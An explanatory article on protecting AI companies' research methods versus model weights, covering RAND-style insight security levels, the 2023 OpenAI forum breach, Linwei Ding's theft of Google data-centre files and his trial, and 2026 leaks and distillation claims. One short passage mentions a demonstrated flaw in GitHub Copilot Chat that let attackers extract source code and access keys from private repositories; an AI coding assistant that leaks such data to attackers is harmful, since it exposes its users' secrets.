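The simplest difference between research notes and model weights is size. At 500 words a page and about 48 bits a word, 2,000 pages of notes come to 48 million bits, which a thief could copy in 48 seconds over a connection of one megabit per second. Copying the uncompressed weights of a trillion-parameter model over the same connection would take 185 days. Limiting bandwidth to one kilobit per second could delay the theft of the weights for years, but it would delay the theft of the notes by only 13 hours.

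The most valuable part of a company's AI research knowledge may fit in a single paragraph. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The researchers saw no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. A short trick may matter more than a complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, even though the system is harder to steal.

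A company can keep model weights off employees' laptops, but not research methods, because researchers have to write code, present results and argue about them. If engineers on five teams need a technique, the company has to protect all five teams.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal research knowledge. They took 38 from the work on weights and added six, including questioning former employees, looking over someone's shoulder and getting information from a researcher through seemingly innocent conversation at a conference. The experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, the recruitment or manipulation of people. They also thought an amateur with a $1,000 budget could use some of the methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems.

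AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase might suggest lines from a secret project to an employee without access to it. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code and access keys from private repositories.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two anonymous sources, and The Star carried the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

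According to those sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Separating those systems from the forum therefore seems to have protected the models, but it couldn't protect the design details employees had posted there. This resembles the spillage in Hillary Clinton's emails, although nothing on OpenAI's forum was legally classified.

The executives kept quiet because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason is weak, since a foreign competitor would have wanted the design details instead. The second may be correct, but the company did not publish its evidence, and a private hacker can sell what he takes. Nobody has reported that a rival used the material.

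After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, a decision he called politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to the dismissal. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the newspaper that OpenAI had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

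### Linwei Ding's copies of Google files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

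The files described the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models, including its custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's description of the files does not mention model weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Building it would have been an enormous project even with the files, so they are best seen as a way to save time.

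Ding did not have to cross an air gap, because he was an employee and the material was on a network he used. He copied more than 2,000 pages in 11 months, or about six a day, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary work by volume alone. The destination was a better warning sign, because an engineer has little reason to keep his employer's chip designs in a personal account.

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Seven counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. They cited his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, where he wrote that he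 planned to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

Judge Vince Chhabria found this insufficient and on August 20 threw out the seven espionage convictions but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

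On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000, and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) as $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

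The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities on October 19. The four are the investment company MiraclePlus and entities connected with it, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not they acted for a government, so the sanctions don't contradict Chhabria's ruling. A court has confirmed the theft, but nobody has proved that Ding stole for the Chinese state.

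### Other incidents in 2026

Public accounts of more recent incidents are short and often mix what a company has admitted with what hackers or competitors allege. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) and *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) come from an incident monitor that uses AI to write its summaries and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Memeburn's *OpenAI code security issue* describes a break-in at OpenAI, and AESOP Academy (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese AI companies.

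| Company | What is fairly well established | What is alleged or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (March) | A packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of code for its programming tool, Claude Code | Whether competitors gained much from the code |
| Anthropic (by April) | It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its models' abilities | That the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude |
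| Mistral AI (May) | The company confirmed a breach and said it had not affected core systems or user data | That a group called TeamPCP took 450 code repositories and training data |
| OpenAI (2026) | Hackers reached two employee devices through a compromised open-source tool and took some credentials | Whether anyone used the credentials |

Mistral's statement doesn't necessarily conflict with the hackers' claim, because a company might not count its code repositories as "core systems". TeamPCP threatened to publish the files if nobody bought them. If the files are genuine, a state could have bought them.

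None of these accounts links a break-in to a government. They are better evidence of how exposed ordinary development work is. The intruders at OpenAI got in through a free tool of the kind that programmers routinely install, and the Claude Code leak happened without an intruder.

### RAND's five levels for research knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels (ISLs), based on the same five kinds of attacker as RAND's scale for model weights. Each level includes the one below it and assumes the company has protected its weights to a suitable standard.

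Their main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that a thief who gets into one learns only part of what the company knows. In their example, a researcher named Dr. Chen chooses training data. Another team has developed a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

| Level | Main additions | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
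| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Basic security, much as for weights | She reads the full recipe in a repository open to all staff |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, and monitoring of staff behaviour | A member of the other compartment writes a summary without the recipe's details and sends it through a logged channel |
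| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and isolated networks | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | Separate, shielded buildings, and no remote work | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she applies through an administrative office, and staff carry the reviewed summary to her on a drive |

At ISL3, a company's security controls begin to resemble a defence contractor's. Each compartment has its own list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Staff can't use personal devices for AI research or plug in outside storage media. The company screens new employees and uses software to flag unusual behaviour. These controls would have obstructed Ding, although someone would still have had to act on the alerts.

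ISL4 is meant to protect against ordinary operations by leading state hackers. At this level, the company moves production work that uses its secret methods onto air-gapped networks, bans wireless internet and outside devices from the rooms where people do such work, and stops using AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. Employees may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review.

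At ISL5, staff can discuss the protected methods only inside approved secure areas, even with each other. Nobody in a top compartment can belong to another one, and anyone who transfers might have to wait out a cooling-off period. The company restricts travel, particularly to places where a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit its researchers, and it might require some staff to live on site.

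Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to constrain daily work noticeably and the top two levels to change how a company operates. As with SL5, secure buildings and vetting can take years to prepare and may need government help. ISL5's rules have no exceptions, even when a critical system is down. The researchers also expect protecting research knowledge to interfere with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company has to restrict conversations and documents as well as access to one large file.

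Compartments also make it harder to notice that two results belong together. Dr. Chen might have spotted a step in the full recipe that would solve a problem in her own work, but the summary would leave that step out. The 9/11 Commission criticised intelligence agencies for a similar failure to combine what they knew. The RAND researchers acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, and suggest organising work to reduce that need. They don't estimate how much slower research would become.

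The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, published literature and the researchers' own experience. Most of the experts worked in security or intelligence, and only one was listed as a specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. They agreed on the first two levels and on the importance of compartments and staff vetting. They disagreed about shielded rooms and soundproofing, which people from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered essential and some traditional cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or too expensive. Because the group included so few AI researchers, its views on how much security a laboratory could tolerate deserve less weight than those on what would stop a spy.

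### Whether to protect weights or ideas

RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 draft both concentrate on weights. One argument for this priority is that ideas spread anyway, because researchers publish papers and change employers. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally doesn't let a company forbid its staff to join a competitor. A departing researcher may not realise that something she knows is a trade secret.

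Some AI research ideas have spread openly. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. The same year, another group published the work behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped make chatbots useful. The Star reported that in 2024 Meta was freely sharing designs that its competitors kept private.

Rivals can also work out methods for themselves. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several tests while using about a tenth as much computing, partly because of better methods. DeepSeek described many of those methods publicly.

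Stolen weights are also more immediately useful than a stolen training recipe, because a thief with only the recipe still needs data, engineers and many chips. DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

The opposing argument is that unpublished methods are now worth as much as weights, or more. A stolen method can improve every model a rival trains afterwards, while stolen weights give the rival one model, which goes out of date when the next one appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a spy who learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication. Even without a stolen model, his country's developers could have used the method to improve all of their own.

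The DeepSeek case also supports this side. It suggests that good methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, which is what American export controls mainly try to create. A government that can't buy enough advanced chips has a strong reason to steal methods that need fewer of them.

Both published examples are papers from 2017 that were published voluntarily, so they provide little evidence about methods that companies now try to keep secret. Outsiders also hear only about the secrets that got out.

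The dispute is largely about how long a method would stay secret if no one stole it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. A company gains little by building a shielded room to protect a technique that a rival would discover in two months anyway, but even imperfect secrecy is valuable if the rival would need three years. No one has published good figures on how many methods fall into each group, and companies may not know themselves until a competitor catches up.

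Whether weights or methods are worth more also depends on the thief. A state with large data centres and capable engineers could get more from methods, while a criminal group or a smaller state would usually get more from weights. It seems sensible for most companies to protect weights first, because the measures are better understood and weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. That doesn't justify leaving methods in a chat channel open to all staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a company that might choose the fourth security level for its weights and the second for its methods. This would be a reasonable compromise for many methods, but the second level isn't designed to stop insiders or states, so a company would need to identify the few methods that need more protection.

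### Where the comparison with government fails

A company's "secret" label doesn't have the legal force of a government classification. Companies rely mainly on contracts and trade-secret law, which help them punish theft more than prevent it. The punishments can also be lighter than those for leaking classified information. Ding faced up to ten years on each theft count and got less than one year in total, while Asif Rahman, the CIA analyst who leaked two Top Secret documents, got 37 months.

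An agency can refuse access to anyone without a clearance, which generally requires citizenship. The Star reported that federal and California law prevents OpenAI from rejecting people because of their nationality. Companies also have a practical reason to avoid a citizenship rule, since by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. RAND's ISL5 would limit the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single government, such as the United States. A company could hardly do this alone, and it might lose some of the people who invented the methods.

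Government agencies have to follow classification rules, but many of AI companies' security measures are voluntary. RAND has identified competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary commitments. Investors may object if a company spends two years dividing its researchers into compartments.

Companies also have to show their products to the public, including competitors, and some methods are visible from outside. For example, once a company released a model that reasoned at length before answering, others knew that the approach worked and could try to copy it.

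Competitors can also train their own models on a product's answers, which is called distillation. If Anthropic's figures are right, the three Chinese companies averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic could lower the limit for each account, but a competitor could open more accounts, and the limit would also affect customers who pay to use the model all day.
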